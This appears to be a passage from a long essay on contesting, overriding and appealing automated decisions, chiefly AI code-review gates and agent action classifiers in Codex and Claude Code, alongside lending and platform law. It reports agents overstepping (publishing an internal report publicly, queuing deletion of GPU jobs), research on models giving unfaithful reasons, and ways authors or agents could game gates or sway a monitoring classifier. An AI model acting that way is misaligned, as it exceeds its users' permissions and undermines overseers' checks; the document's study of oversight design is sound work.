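The factors behind a decision are easy to find in a points table but may not be in a complex model. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders in a circular that they could not use complex algorithms for credit decisions if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

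A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the checklist on the bureau's sample notice, which lets a lender tick reasons such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". In the published version, the CFPB (2024) explained that ticking the closest available reason is not enough if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm rejects someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the shops she uses, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. Knowing the real reason helps an applicant contest the decision. If she is told that her income was too low, she may send in her payslips and lose again, but if she learns that her profession counted against her, she can point out if the lender recorded the wrong one.

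The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in litigation. The circulars imposed no legal requirements of their own. The duty to give reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, as does the ban on ticking the closest reason, which the 2023 circular was quoting. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, which concern disparate impact (neutral-looking practices that fall harder on a protected group), statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. None of them concerns the notices. In late 2026 a lender with a complex model must therefore still give specific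 and accurate reasons, but it no longer has the bureau's official examples of inadequate ones.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information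 to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The Court tied this right to the customer's ability to contest the decision. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Both 2026 papers dispute whether such an explanation helps anyone to contest a decision.

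### Why common explanations rarely overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues begin by separating three decisions that are easy to run together. In code review, let $y = 1$ if the change has a real defect. Let $x$ stand for the true facts of the kind that the reviewer considers, $p(x)$ for the probability of a defect given those facts, and $\tau$ for the threshold at which the gate blocks. The reviewer has only its own estimate $\hat{p}$ and its own version of the facts, $\tilde{x}$, which may contain errors. The gate should block under these conditions:

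$$\text{ideally: } y = 1 \qquad \text{on the true facts: } p(x) > \tau \qquad \text{in practice: } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

An author can object that the reviewer misread or misjudged the facts, or that it judged them properly but her change is still sound. The second objection will be common where the gate blocks changes over severe problems even when their probability is low.

The paper then examines what a person can prove when an explanation from any of three popular methods clashes with common sense, assuming that common sense is right. With all three methods, she can prove that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, but not that it made one in her case.

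The simplest example is a counterfactual. Suppose the shop's engineer discovers that the reviewer would have passed her change if she had given one variable a different name. The name doesn't affect what the program does, so either the block on the original or the pass for the renamed version must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which.

LIME tests many small variations of an input and fits a simple formula to the model's scores to show which features raise or lower them. If the formula fits the scores closely enough and shows that adding a safety check raises the predicted risk, some of the model's estimates must be inaccurate. The decision to block can still be correct, because an inaccurate estimate may fall on the right side of the threshold.

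An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision nearly always stays the same. Suppose the reviewer blocks 95% of nearby changes that build a query by joining pieces of text. The engineer knows this is harmless when programmers wrote every piece themselves. If more than 5% of these changes are harmless in this way, the reviewer must be blocking some of them wrongly. Her own change includes a customer's text, so it may well not be one of those blocked wrongly.

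Since most models make errors somewhere, Freiesleben and colleagues regard such findings as very weak grounds for reversing a particular decision. Huang and Grote set a lower bar, counting a decision as contestable if the person can obtain evidence strong enough to start a review, even if it is not strong enough to overturn the decision. Under both views, the renamed variable might justify a second look at the engineer's change, but it should not be enough to get the change merged.

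Huang and Grote also identify a case in which a counterfactual is powerful evidence. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be all the evidence a rejected job applicant needs, because an employer may not take race into account. Similarly, an engineer might discover that the gate would have passed identical code from a more senior colleague. That would be evidence of a violation at a company whose policy is to judge the code alone, but not necessarily at Meta, whose RADAR system openly considers the author's role and experience. It wouldn't help the engineer get the code through, since they can't become senior in time. One explanation will seldom help people both contest a decision and comply with it, because counterfactuals useful for contesting usually concern things people can't change, while complying requires knowing what they can change.

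Whoever picks the explanation has a good deal of power, because a decision maker with something to hide can offer a true but harmless counterfactual. Offering every counterfactual is impractical because features can matter in combination. For example, a model might reject a woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same record. Two forbidden features make three combinations to test, and ten make 1,023.

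Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the system. They would limit the number of questions, since unlimited access could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. A gate owner has another reason for a limit, because with unlimited attempts a code author, or an AI agent writing code for her, could search for a version that passes but keeps the flaw. Someone from the security team could act as the case worker.

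Engineers should get more from an explanation than the laypeople Huang and Grote have in mind. In one of their examples, a health model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He can use the explanation only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition. The shop's engineer usually knows the equivalent things about her code, so she can use an explanation if the notice includes the claim she needs to test.

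### Evidence that can lift a block

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that, by the decision maker's own standards, can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, errors in the input facts, and overlooked facts that would change the result.

#### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process. Models that differ only in choices like these can perform equally well overall and still disagree about a particular case. Suppose the gate owner runs ten such reviewers on the engineer's change, and six block it while four pass it. Whatever the correct decision is, at least four of them got it wrong. In general, the probability that a model drawn from such a set decides wrongly is at least the smaller of the two shares:

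$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{block}),\,P(\text{pass})\}$$

In this example that is 40%, which is a good reason to have a person look at the change but a weaker reason to lift the block outright, since most of the reviewers still favour it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result assumes that they had accurate facts. Like the Claude Code team's voting agents, they may all be missing the same fact. Repeated runs of a single language model are a less expensive substitute for separately trained reviewers, but they are more likely to share the same blind spots.

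The gate owner should set the number of runs in advance and count every result. Otherwise authors can exploit disagreement between runs by repeating the check until it passes. If each run has a 40% chance of passing, five runs will produce at least one pass about 92% of the time, whether or not the flaw is real.

#### Wrong input facts

Suppose the reviewer assumed that the shop uses version 2 of a database library, which inserts customers' text straight into the query. The shop actually uses version 4, which keeps that text separate from the query, and the engineer can prove this with the project's list of dependencies. She then needs a second review based on the correct version, because the error isn't a reason to lift the block if the verdict would have been the same without it.

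Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the facts used in their case and letting them test corrected ones. Huang and Grote give much the same advice, using the example of Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income. She might discover the error if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, because she could see that hers already was. But she wouldn't discover it if the bank gave her a counterfactual about another factor. It would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right. A gate can do the same by listing the files and library versions that the reviewer used.

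#### Overlooked facts

The engineer objects that the reviewer left out the upstream service. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this situation to one where a professor accuses a student of cheating and she produces her drafts and handwritten notes. The professor should consider them because a judgement should rest on all the available evidence. The paper proves that an ideal decision maker makes, on average, no more mistakes with extra evidence than without it.

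That theorem covers evidence on either side. An engineer with a deadline will mainly submit evidence that helps her. For example, she will mention the upstream service but not the nightly import job that skips it. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides want different outcomes. In code review, the gate owner can partly solve the problem by asking the engineer for a complete list of what calls her function, which would include the import job.

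### When the AI reviewer writes its own reasons

A lender that scores applicants by adding up points can calculate how much each factor contributed to a decision. An AI reviewer built on a language model generates its explanation as more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what produced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the decision.

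Experiments have found large gaps between the reasons models give and what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions for models that reason at length before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

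Those models are old by late-2026 standards, and hints in test questions are quite different from faults in code, so the rates may not carry over to current reviewers. The experiments still show that a model can give an explanation that reads well but leaves out the decisive factor.

An AI reviewer might block a change because the description contains the words "urgent fix", or because it associates a file name with past faults, but give unchecked text as the reason. If the engineer refutes that reason, the original cause is still there on the next run, so the reviewer blocks the change again and gives a different reason. She could refute every reason it gives and still not get her change through.

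A reason can also be true but unfaithful. If customers' text does reach the database, she should fix the code, whatever led the model to flag it. Faithfulness matters more to the gate owner, who can't correct a reviewer's habits without knowing what triggers its blocks. It also matters more in lending, where the notice is meant partly to expose discrimination, which a plausible substitute for the real reason would hide.

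Even if models don't explain their decisions faithfully, a gate owner can require the reviewer to produce evidence that someone can check without trusting the model, and have the gate block only if the evidence passes the check. The reviewer might write a test that fails on the new code, cite the exact rule that a line breaks, or build an exploit, which is a working demonstration of the attack. A separate program then runs the test or the exploit. If the gate blocks because the exploit worked, the stated reason is the cause of the block, whatever first made the model suspicious.

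The engineer can also check a block much faster when the reason given is a working exploit. Suppose the exploit is a piece of search text that makes the order page return every customer's orders. She can run it through the whole system in a test environment, including the service that is supposed to stop it. If she gets every customer's orders back, the exploit works and the dispute is settled, but if she gets none, she has shown that the attack fails by that route.

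Checkable evidence still needs interpretation. An exploit that works on her project alone doesn't prove that customers could use it against the live shop. A failing test may rest on a mistaken idea of what the code should do, and someone has to judge whether a cited rule applies. Some serious faults are hard to demonstrate, such as those that appear only when two processes run at the same instant. If the gate blocks only on proven findings, it will let more of these faults through. A gate owner could let an unproven finding of a severe fault block work briefly while a person examines it, and leave other unproven findings as comments.

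### A block notice, poor and usable

The shop's engineer might receive this:

> Merge blocked. Critical: possible SQL injection. This change does not meet our security policy. Please validate user input and try again.

SQL injection is an attack in which text typed by a customer runs as a command on the database. The notice is polite and may be correct, but it refers to a policy without giving the rule, and the only action it offers is to comply. She can't tell from it how the text would reach the database, how likely the flaw is, or what the reviewer had access to.

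A usable version might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | The AI code reviewer blocked version 7c1e of this change at 4:02 pm. |
| Rule | Database security, rule 4, version 12: customers' text must never become part of a database command. |
| Evidence | Line 88 joins the search text to the query. The attached exploit retrieves every customer's orders when run on this project alone. |
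| Material reviewed | The orders project. The reviewer found no check there and had no access to the services that call this function. |
| Confidence | Four of five runs reported this flaw. Engineers confirmed 31 of the last 50 findings under this rule. |
| How to fix | Send the search text as a query parameter, so that the database treats it as data. Then run the exploit again. |
| How to contest | List everything that calls this function and link to the check on each route, or show that the exploit fails on each route in the test environment. |
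| Who decides | The security engineer on call, by 4:30 pm. |

The confidence line shows how often checked findings were right, not the model's own estimate. Under this rule, 62% were right. That is far above the 5% at which blocking for a flaw this serious becomes worthwhile, but more than a third were wrong, so the engineer has no reason to feel foolish for objecting.

The line on the material reviewed immediately shows the colleague whose work was blocked what the reviewer could have missed. The instructions for contesting the block ask her to cover every route.

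A notice this long can hide what she needs most at four in the afternoon. The gate owner could show the decision, the fix and the way to contest it first, and put the rest in a collapsed section. If the reviewer found nine other things, they belong in ordinary comments. Similarly, according to the CFPB's commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The recommended fix is also more useful than the redundant check she would otherwise have added, because a query parameter protects the database whichever route the text takes. Even if she is sure the block is wrong, she may reasonably choose the fix, since it could take five minutes and an argument could take thirty. The notice should then let her record that she complied but disputes the finding. Without that option, the team may count her change as another confirmed fault and raise the figure of 31 out of 50 without good reason.

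## Overrides: proceeding in spite of the block

At half past four the on-call security engineer still hasn't answered. The shop's engineer can show that another service checks the search text on the route customers normally take, but she hasn't finished listing what else calls her function. If she misses the five o'clock deployment, the shop will lose orders all night. She may reasonably want to ship now without claiming that the reviewer is wrong, and for that she needs an override. Its terms depend on settings the gate owner chose long before.

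### The settings of an override

The gate owner has to decide who may grant an override. Letting authors override blocks on their own work avoids delay, and nobody knows the code better, but they are also the ones facing the deadline. A peer has less at stake in the release and may remember the nightly import job, though teammates often share deadlines and may need the same favour next week. The gate owner is under less deadline pressure and hears from many teams, so can more easily notice when the same wrong finding recurs, but may be unavailable when the request arrives.

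An override can cover one finding, one change or a whole class of changes. If it covers one finding, a second critical finding on the same pull request still blocks the merge. If it covers the whole change, the pull request can merge with both findings, even if nobody has looked at the second. An override for a class, such as "ignore this rule in the orders project", saves people from repeatedly arguing about the same rule. But it also lets through any real flaw the rule would have caught, so it is effectively a policy change and should be decided by whoever sets the policy.

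An override can be limited to one version of the code or given an expiry date. Tying it to version 7c1e prevents anyone from using it for later edits, but the engineer then needs a new override even to correct a typo. An expiry date suits an exception with a temporary cause, such as an old library that the team will replace in March. But code that has already shipped stays in service after the override expires, so the date protects customers only if someone is required to fix the code by then.

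Asking for a reason makes the engineer commit to a claim that someone can check later. A short list of reasons is quick to use and easy to count. Free text is more informative, but engineers often just write "urgent". In either format, the gate owner should log "the finding is wrong" separately from "the finding is right, but we have to ship", because the first calls for correcting the reviewer and the second for repairing the code.

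Notices of an override should go to the people who will bear the consequences, such as whoever is on call that night, because they can watch for trouble and undo the change. Telling managers deters careless overrides, but also some justified ones. Notices sent to forty people tend to go unread.

The gate owner can also make some findings impossible to override. That guards against a hurried decision or a stolen account, but a wrong block then stays in place until somebody changes the rule.

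### Dismissals, bypass requests and administrators on GitHub

GitHub's code quality gate has one of the easiest overrides in common use. The gate blocks a merge over any finding at or above a severity chosen by an administrator, and GitHub instructs anyone with write access to the repository to fix or dismiss each one. An author may well be able to dismiss a finding on her own change. She has to deal with every blocking finding separately, so she at least sees each one. But if the administrator has set the gate to block on everything, she may face a dozen trivial notes and can get into the habit of dismissing them.

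The same gate can also block a change because tests run too little of the code. GitHub's instructions for this type of block mention adding or changing tests, but not dismissing the block. An accurate coverage figure can still lead to a bad block, even though the figure itself can't be disputed. Suppose that tests run 500 of a project's 1,000 lines, and an author deletes 100 tested lines that the project no longer needs. Coverage falls from 50% to 44%, although the remaining code is as well tested as before. If the gate allows a drop of only one percentage point, the author has to write tests for code she didn't change or persuade an administrator to step in.

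GitHub's secret scanning includes push protection, which stops an author from uploading a commit (a saved set of changes) that contains a password or access key. According to GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection*, authors can bypass the block at their own discretion by default. If the organisation turns on delegated bypass, most authors have to send a request to designated reviewers, who receive a link to it by email. Each request shows who tried to upload what, when, and to which file and repository. *About delegated bypass for push protection* adds that people on the bypass list can still let their own uploads through by giving a reason, and that an organisation's owners can always do so.

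The stricter arrangement suits exposed passwords. An author can revert a faulty line of code, but someone may copy an exposed password before she deletes it, so the only real remedy is to replace the password everywhere it is used. Many blocks will still be wrong because the flagged "password" is a dummy value in a test.

A request expires if nobody answers it within seven days, so silence has the same effect as a refusal. A week may suit an open-source volunteer, but it wouldn't help the shop's engineer unless the reviewers had also promised to answer within minutes. GitHub adds any comment from the reviewer to the request's timeline, so a refusal can come with an explanation.

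According to an unofficial guide at git.cynarski.dev, someone who bypasses the block directly has three hours to upload the commit before having to start again. One of the reasons they can select is "I'll fix it later", which creates an open alert, so an author who uploads a real password for convenience leaves a record that it still needs fixing. The guide also says that an approved request covers future commits containing the same secret. This saves authors from making repeated requests about the same dummy key, but if the reviewer approved a real key by mistake, the author can upload it again without another review.

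GitHub also lets an organisation use an app to decide the requests automatically. An app that approves known dummy keys in a test folder would save time. But if the app relies on an AI model, one AI system can lift another's block without a person judging the exception.

Administrators can usually bypass an entire check. Tenki, a company that sells an AI reviewer, argues that this is an advantage of delivering reviews as required checks instead of comments. Ordinary contributors can't override a failed check, and when an administrator does, the audit log records who bypassed which check, on which pull request and when.

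The record is useful, but an override applies to the whole check. The check reports a single result for everything the reviewer found, so an administrator who overrides it because of one finding lets the others through too. Tenki's list of what the log contains doesn't include a reason for the override, so a team that wants one has to collect it separately. Administrators have this power because they manage the repository, and they may not be qualified to judge a security finding. In a small team, the administrator may also be the author of the blocked change.

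### Emergency overrides

An emergency override, often called break-glass access, takes effect at once, and someone reviews it afterwards. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company runs one at large scale. Google uses Borg to run its services on its machines. When someone tries to start a program there, Binary Authorization checks it against its service's policy. By default, the code must come from Google's main repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it, and Google must be able to trace the running program back to its source. Borg won't start a program that doesn't meet the policy.

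At Google, an engineer who needs to run unreviewed code to repair an outage can do so by setting an emergency flag and submitting a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another process checks for running programs that don't meet their policy, including any started under the emergency procedure, and alerts the service's owners.

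The snapshot matters because whoever reviews the override needs to see exactly what ran, and code written during an outage may never have reached the repository. The service's own team can repair the program, but the security team has no stake in the service and is better placed to ask whether there was an emergency at all. The daily check partly serves the purpose of an expiry date. It keeps reminding the owners about the emergency repair but leaves it running, because stopping it automatically might bring the outage back.

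Google built this system to stop an employee acting alone from using unreviewed code to reach users' data. The emergency flag lets an employee do that, so Google is relying on detection where it would normally rely on prevention. Detection works well against employees who are careless or who would have to explain themselves the next day, but less well against an intruder using a stolen account, who has no reason to fear being questioned. Google limits the danger by allowing only the people responsible for running a service to start programs under that service's identity.

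Cloudflare's "break glass" comment has the same basic design, in which the change goes ahead and the system logs it. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes a version for customers, who add a label to a deployment to get it past the policy. The service writes every use to an audit log, which the customer can inspect by hand or use to trigger alerts. If the customer does neither, engineers can bypass the policy without anyone noticing. The log also includes labelled deployments that would have met the policy anyway, so an engineer who adds the label to everything as a precaution makes the real exceptions harder to find.

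A team adopting this model has to define in advance what counts as an emergency. The shop might decide that lost orders count and a promised launch date does not. The team also has to make sure that an emergency override takes the author more effort overall than the ordinary route. If she can override the block in ten seconds with no follow-up, while an ordinary request takes half an hour, people will treat most deadlines as emergencies.

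### When an AI reviewer refuses what its user wants

AI coding agents have led to a newer kind of gate that blocks individual actions. An agent working for an engineer may try to delete files, contact an outside server or change a shared database. Developers used to have the agent ask her each time, but many users approved nearly everything or wrote permission rules so broad that the agent seldom had to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer modes in which a second AI system decides instead. That system sometimes blocks an action the engineer wants, which puts her in much the same position as the author of a blocked pull request. Both companies have had to decide how much weight the system should give to what she says.

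#### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox where it can usually edit the project's files but can't reach the network. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how these approvals work when the user has handed them to an AI reviewer, which is another Codex agent. The reviewer receives a condensed transcript of the session and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything.

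If the reviewer denies the action, it sends its reasons to the working agent. Codex adds an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route, and to continue only in a materially safer way or else stop and ask the user. A turn is the agent's work on one request from the user, and it ends with a warning after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

The user can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one of them. Her approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The reviewer takes the approval into account when it checks the retry, but can deny the action again if the policy does not let users overrule that class of denial.

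The policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* allows low-risk and medium-risk actions unless a rule forbids them. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has given sufficient authorisation and no rule forbids it, and it always denies critical-risk actions. Her approval therefore supplies the missing fact if the reviewer refused a high-risk action because it couldn't tell whether the user wanted it, but makes no difference if the reviewer refused the action as critical.

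For that second group, what Codex calls an override is a request that the reviewer reconsider its own refusal. This is easier to defend here than it would be for a merge gate, because the user can often run the command herself.

Limiting an approval to one action keeps a tired user from authorising more than she meant to, but she may have to approve the same action repeatedly. In *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complains about this repetition and wishes for a way to approve something "from now on". OpenAI advises changing the sandbox to permit common safe work, with narrow rules for particular commands and folders. This replaces repeated overrides with a policy change that someone can read and review.

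*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for how often this happens at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

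The reviewer rarely interrupts people, but these figures don't establish whether its seven denials were right. In a separate sample, it accepted 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. If it refused such actions at the same 0.9% rate here, that would account for six or seven denials in 720. Users might therefore have allowed all seven actions, but the denials could still have been right, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Someone would have to examine each denial, and seven cases would still be too few for a reliable error rate.

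The reviewer also misses some violations. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. OpenAI released a new version around the end of July 2026, so the figures and the details of the override may have changed.

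#### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code is auto mode, in which a classifier based on a Claude model checks actions that could do real damage. As in Codex, the agent receives the reason for a denial and an instruction to look for a safer path. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the limit as three denials in a row or 20 in total, after which the system turns to the human. If no human is present, it ends the process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this handover as a return to manual approval, so after repeated denials a person decides whether the agent may proceed.

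Anthropic divides the rules by what can lift them:

| Kind of rule | Does the user's explicit request lift it? | What else can |
|---|---|---|
| Soft denial, for example of a forced push that overwrites shared history | yes, if she names the exact action | a written exception, including one she adds herself |
| Hard denial, for example of sending private data outside | no | leaving auto mode, or running the command herself |
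| Denial in the organisation's managed permissions | no | an administrator changing the setting |

The classifier interprets consent narrowly, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does. A user who disagrees with a denial can mark it for retry in a list of recent denials, or state exactly what she wants done in her next message.

A developer can override an organisation's soft denial by adding an exception that matches it. Anthropic points this out and advises organisations to use managed permissions, which take effect before the classifier runs, to block anything that must never happen.

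The two companies also differ in what they let their reviewers read. The Codex reviewer typically gets the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. Anthropic's classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could argue the classifier into a bad decision, and tool output because it could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including them, the classifier did worse at spotting agents that had overstepped. But without them, the classifier can lack facts that would clear an action. If an agent has looked up whether a repository is public, for instance, the answer may not reach the classifier unless the user states it. A merge gate could filter its inputs in a similar way, by accepting a test result or a list of callers from a system it trusts and ignoring the author's insistence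 that the change is safe.

Anthropic's published error rates show why users need a way to challenge a block. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), the classifier would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so five in six of its blocks would be wrong. Anthropic considers wrong blocks tolerable because they usually lead to only a single retry, but a person who misses a release because of one loses far more.

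Even a low rate of wrong denials also adds up over a session. If each of 25 harmless actions has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly denied, about one session in ten will include at least one wrong denial. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial, counting both correct and wrong ones.

In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission, such as treating "clean up the PR" as consent to a forced push. Anthropic reports finding no change to the instructions that fixes this without losing more than it gains. A reviewer that can weigh a person's consent can also misjudge it, which is a reason to record overrides as explicit approvals of a named action rather than have a model infer them from conversation.

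### Blocks that nobody on the spot may override

Some of the actions in Anthropic's records show why an absolute block is appealing. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units that run software on shared machines) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. If a user in a hurry had approved either action, she couldn't have undone it, and much of the loss would have fallen on other people.

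Whether an override is acceptable depends on who would bear the harm and whether it could be reversed. A developer who wants to delete her own scratch files is entitled to take that risk, and the Codex reviewer allows some nominally risky actions when the user has clearly asked for them. A change that might harm others can go out under an emergency override if the harm would be easy to reverse and someone is watching for it. If the harm would be permanent and fall on people who had no say, reviewing the override the next day is too late to protect them.

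A calculation makes the case more precise. Let $p$ be the share of a gate's blocks that are right, and let $r_{\text{wrong}}$ and $r_{\text{right}}$ be the shares of wrong and right blocks that people would lift if they could. As before, $C_{\text{delay}}$ is the harm from holding up a sound change and $C_{\text{defect}}$ the harm from shipping a real defect. Allowing overrides then saves $(1-p)\,r_{\text{wrong}}\,C_{\text{delay}}$ per block on average and costs $p\,r_{\text{right}}\,C_{\text{defect}}$. It does more good than harm if

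$$\frac{r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}} > \frac{p\,C_{\text{defect}}}{(1-p)\,C_{\text{delay}}}$$

The left side measures how well people tell wrong blocks from right ones. In the example at the start, authors who had to show what made a finding false lifted 80% of wrong blocks and 5% of right ones, a ratio of 16. In the invented figures for the database flaw, 62% of findings under the rule are right, a real flaw costs \$57,000 and a missed release costs \$3,000, so the right side is 31. Since 16 is less than 31, even fairly careful overrides would lose the shop money on balance, because the few real flaws they let through cost so much. If a leak would cost \$1 million, the ratio would have to exceed 540, and someone deciding at 4:50 p.m. is unlikely to judge that well.

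The formula leaves out overrides that are worthwhile even though the finding is right, as when an outage is doing more damage than the flaw would. It also treats $C_{\text{delay}}$ as a modest, known amount, which is the weakest point in the case for an absolute block. Suppose intruders are already copying customers' data and the blocked change would shut them out. Delay might then also cost \$1 million, which would lower the required ratio to about 1.6, and almost any sensible person should have the power to override. A gate that checks only the code can't detect this kind of emergency. Google provides an emergency route even in its system for protecting users' data, where the case for absolute blocks is about as strong as it gets.

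An absolute block is therefore best limited to actions that no plausible emergency would call for. Publishing customers' records on a public website is one, since it's hard to imagine an outage that would require it. Blocking on "any critical security finding" is far too broad, because it would stop both harmless code and urgent repairs. Hospitals have the same problem with "hard stops", which prevent a doctor from completing an order.

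#### "No human approval can override these gates"

Some vendors present the lack of an override as a selling point. Writing for CodeAnt AI, which sells an AI reviewer, Sood (2026) argues in *Should AI Code Review Be Mandatory or Optional at First?* that teams can safely make human review optional because the product blocks security vulnerabilities, failed tests and breaches of coding standards, and "No human approval can override these gates."

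A colleague who approves a pull request may have considered only its design, and her approval shouldn't silently cancel a security finding she never read. That is a reason to keep approvals and overrides separate, so that whoever lifts a block knows she is doing it, but not a reason to stop everyone from lifting one.

The same article also warns against "the missing escape hatch". Its example is an urgent repair that the gate blocks because test coverage has fallen by 2%. Sood recommends letting technical leads override quality gates if they justify doing so, with an automatic follow-up task to fix the problem within 48 hours. Urgent repairs would also get their own branch, where the gate still scans for security faults but doesn't block on coverage. Perhaps the absolute claim applies only to security and the exceptions only to quality. But the original list includes failed tests and coding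 standards, which most teams would count as quality.

The article's sample configuration has one line that sets security checks to "blocking" and another that sets the severity at which they block. Even if no approval on a single pull request can override the gate, anyone who can edit that file can turn the gate off for everyone, so it matters a good deal who has that access.

#### Someone who can change the rule

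An absolute block is acceptable only if a named person can change the rule behind it, since otherwise the AI system's decision is final. At Google, each service's policy is code, and changing it requires a review like any other change. OpenAI (2026) similarly reports that, in its own use of Codex, administrators set requirements that users can't override, including one that keeps the agent inside its sandbox. The company also tests different configurations with different teams.

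Changing a rule is slower than overriding a block, partly by design. The person who changes the rule is usually not the one with the deadline, and has to write something that will also make sense for later cases. But the change also affects those later cases. If the security team loosens the database rule at ten to five to release one repair, the rule may still be loose in six months. An exception that names the repair and expires the same week would be safer.

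The arrangement must also allow for the gate failing. A reviewer that times out hasn't found a problem, and OpenAI tells the Codex agent this, but the action still doesn't run. If an absolute block treats a missing answer as a refusal, an outage at the AI provider also delays urgent repairs. Google's emergency procedure also serves as a backup in this situation. A company that doesn't want an emergency route could have a security engineer check the work by hand whenever the AI reviewer is unavailable.

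The named person also has to be reachable, with a deputy for nights and holidays. If the security engineer on call can decide within ten minutes, a wrong block costs the shop perhaps \$100 instead of \$3,000. By the same formula, letting an author override the database finding would then be worthwhile only if she were more than 900 times as likely to lift a wrong block as a right one. The shop could justify refusing her that power, but only while someone is available to decide.

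## Appeals: having the block decided again

An override could get the engineer's fix out at five, but the shop still wouldn't know whether its AI reviewer was right to block it. To find out, somebody has to decide the case again. Until then, the next person who changes the search function may well get the same finding and have the same argument with whoever is on call.

The judge in an appeal has to decide the question on its merits, in this case whether customers' text reaches the database unchecked. Losing orders is a good reason for an override but irrelevant to an appeal. If the judge rules that a check in another service counts as long as it covers every route, the gate owner can add that to the reviewer's instructions so that later authors don't have to appeal the same point.

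The judge may also find that the block was right for a reason neither side had raised, such as the nightly import job. If the engineer had overridden the block as a false finding, the log would have recorded it as the reviewer's mistake.

Software companies have published very little about appeals against AI reviewers. The best evidence of how an appeals system works comes from social media platforms, which have handled well over a hundred million appeals under a European law that prescribes the steps.

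### What European law requires of platforms

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must give a user a statement of reasons when it removes their post, shows it to fewer people, stops paying them or suspends their account. The platform must state what it did and for how long, the facts it relied on, and whether it used automation to detect the content or make the decision. It must also name the law or term of service that the post broke, explain how the post broke it, and tell the user how to object. The reasons must be specific enough for the user to do so. Before the Act, objections to a ban were often ignored, according to heise online's *50 million times right*.

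Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, and either way it must send her a reasoned answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

Under that last rule, a model could sort the complaints and draft every answer, and a member of staff could approve each draft after a few seconds, because the article sets no minimum for how much a person must read. A software team that promises "human review" should therefore say what the human does, for instance that she reads the code and the author's evidence before seeing the model's assessment.

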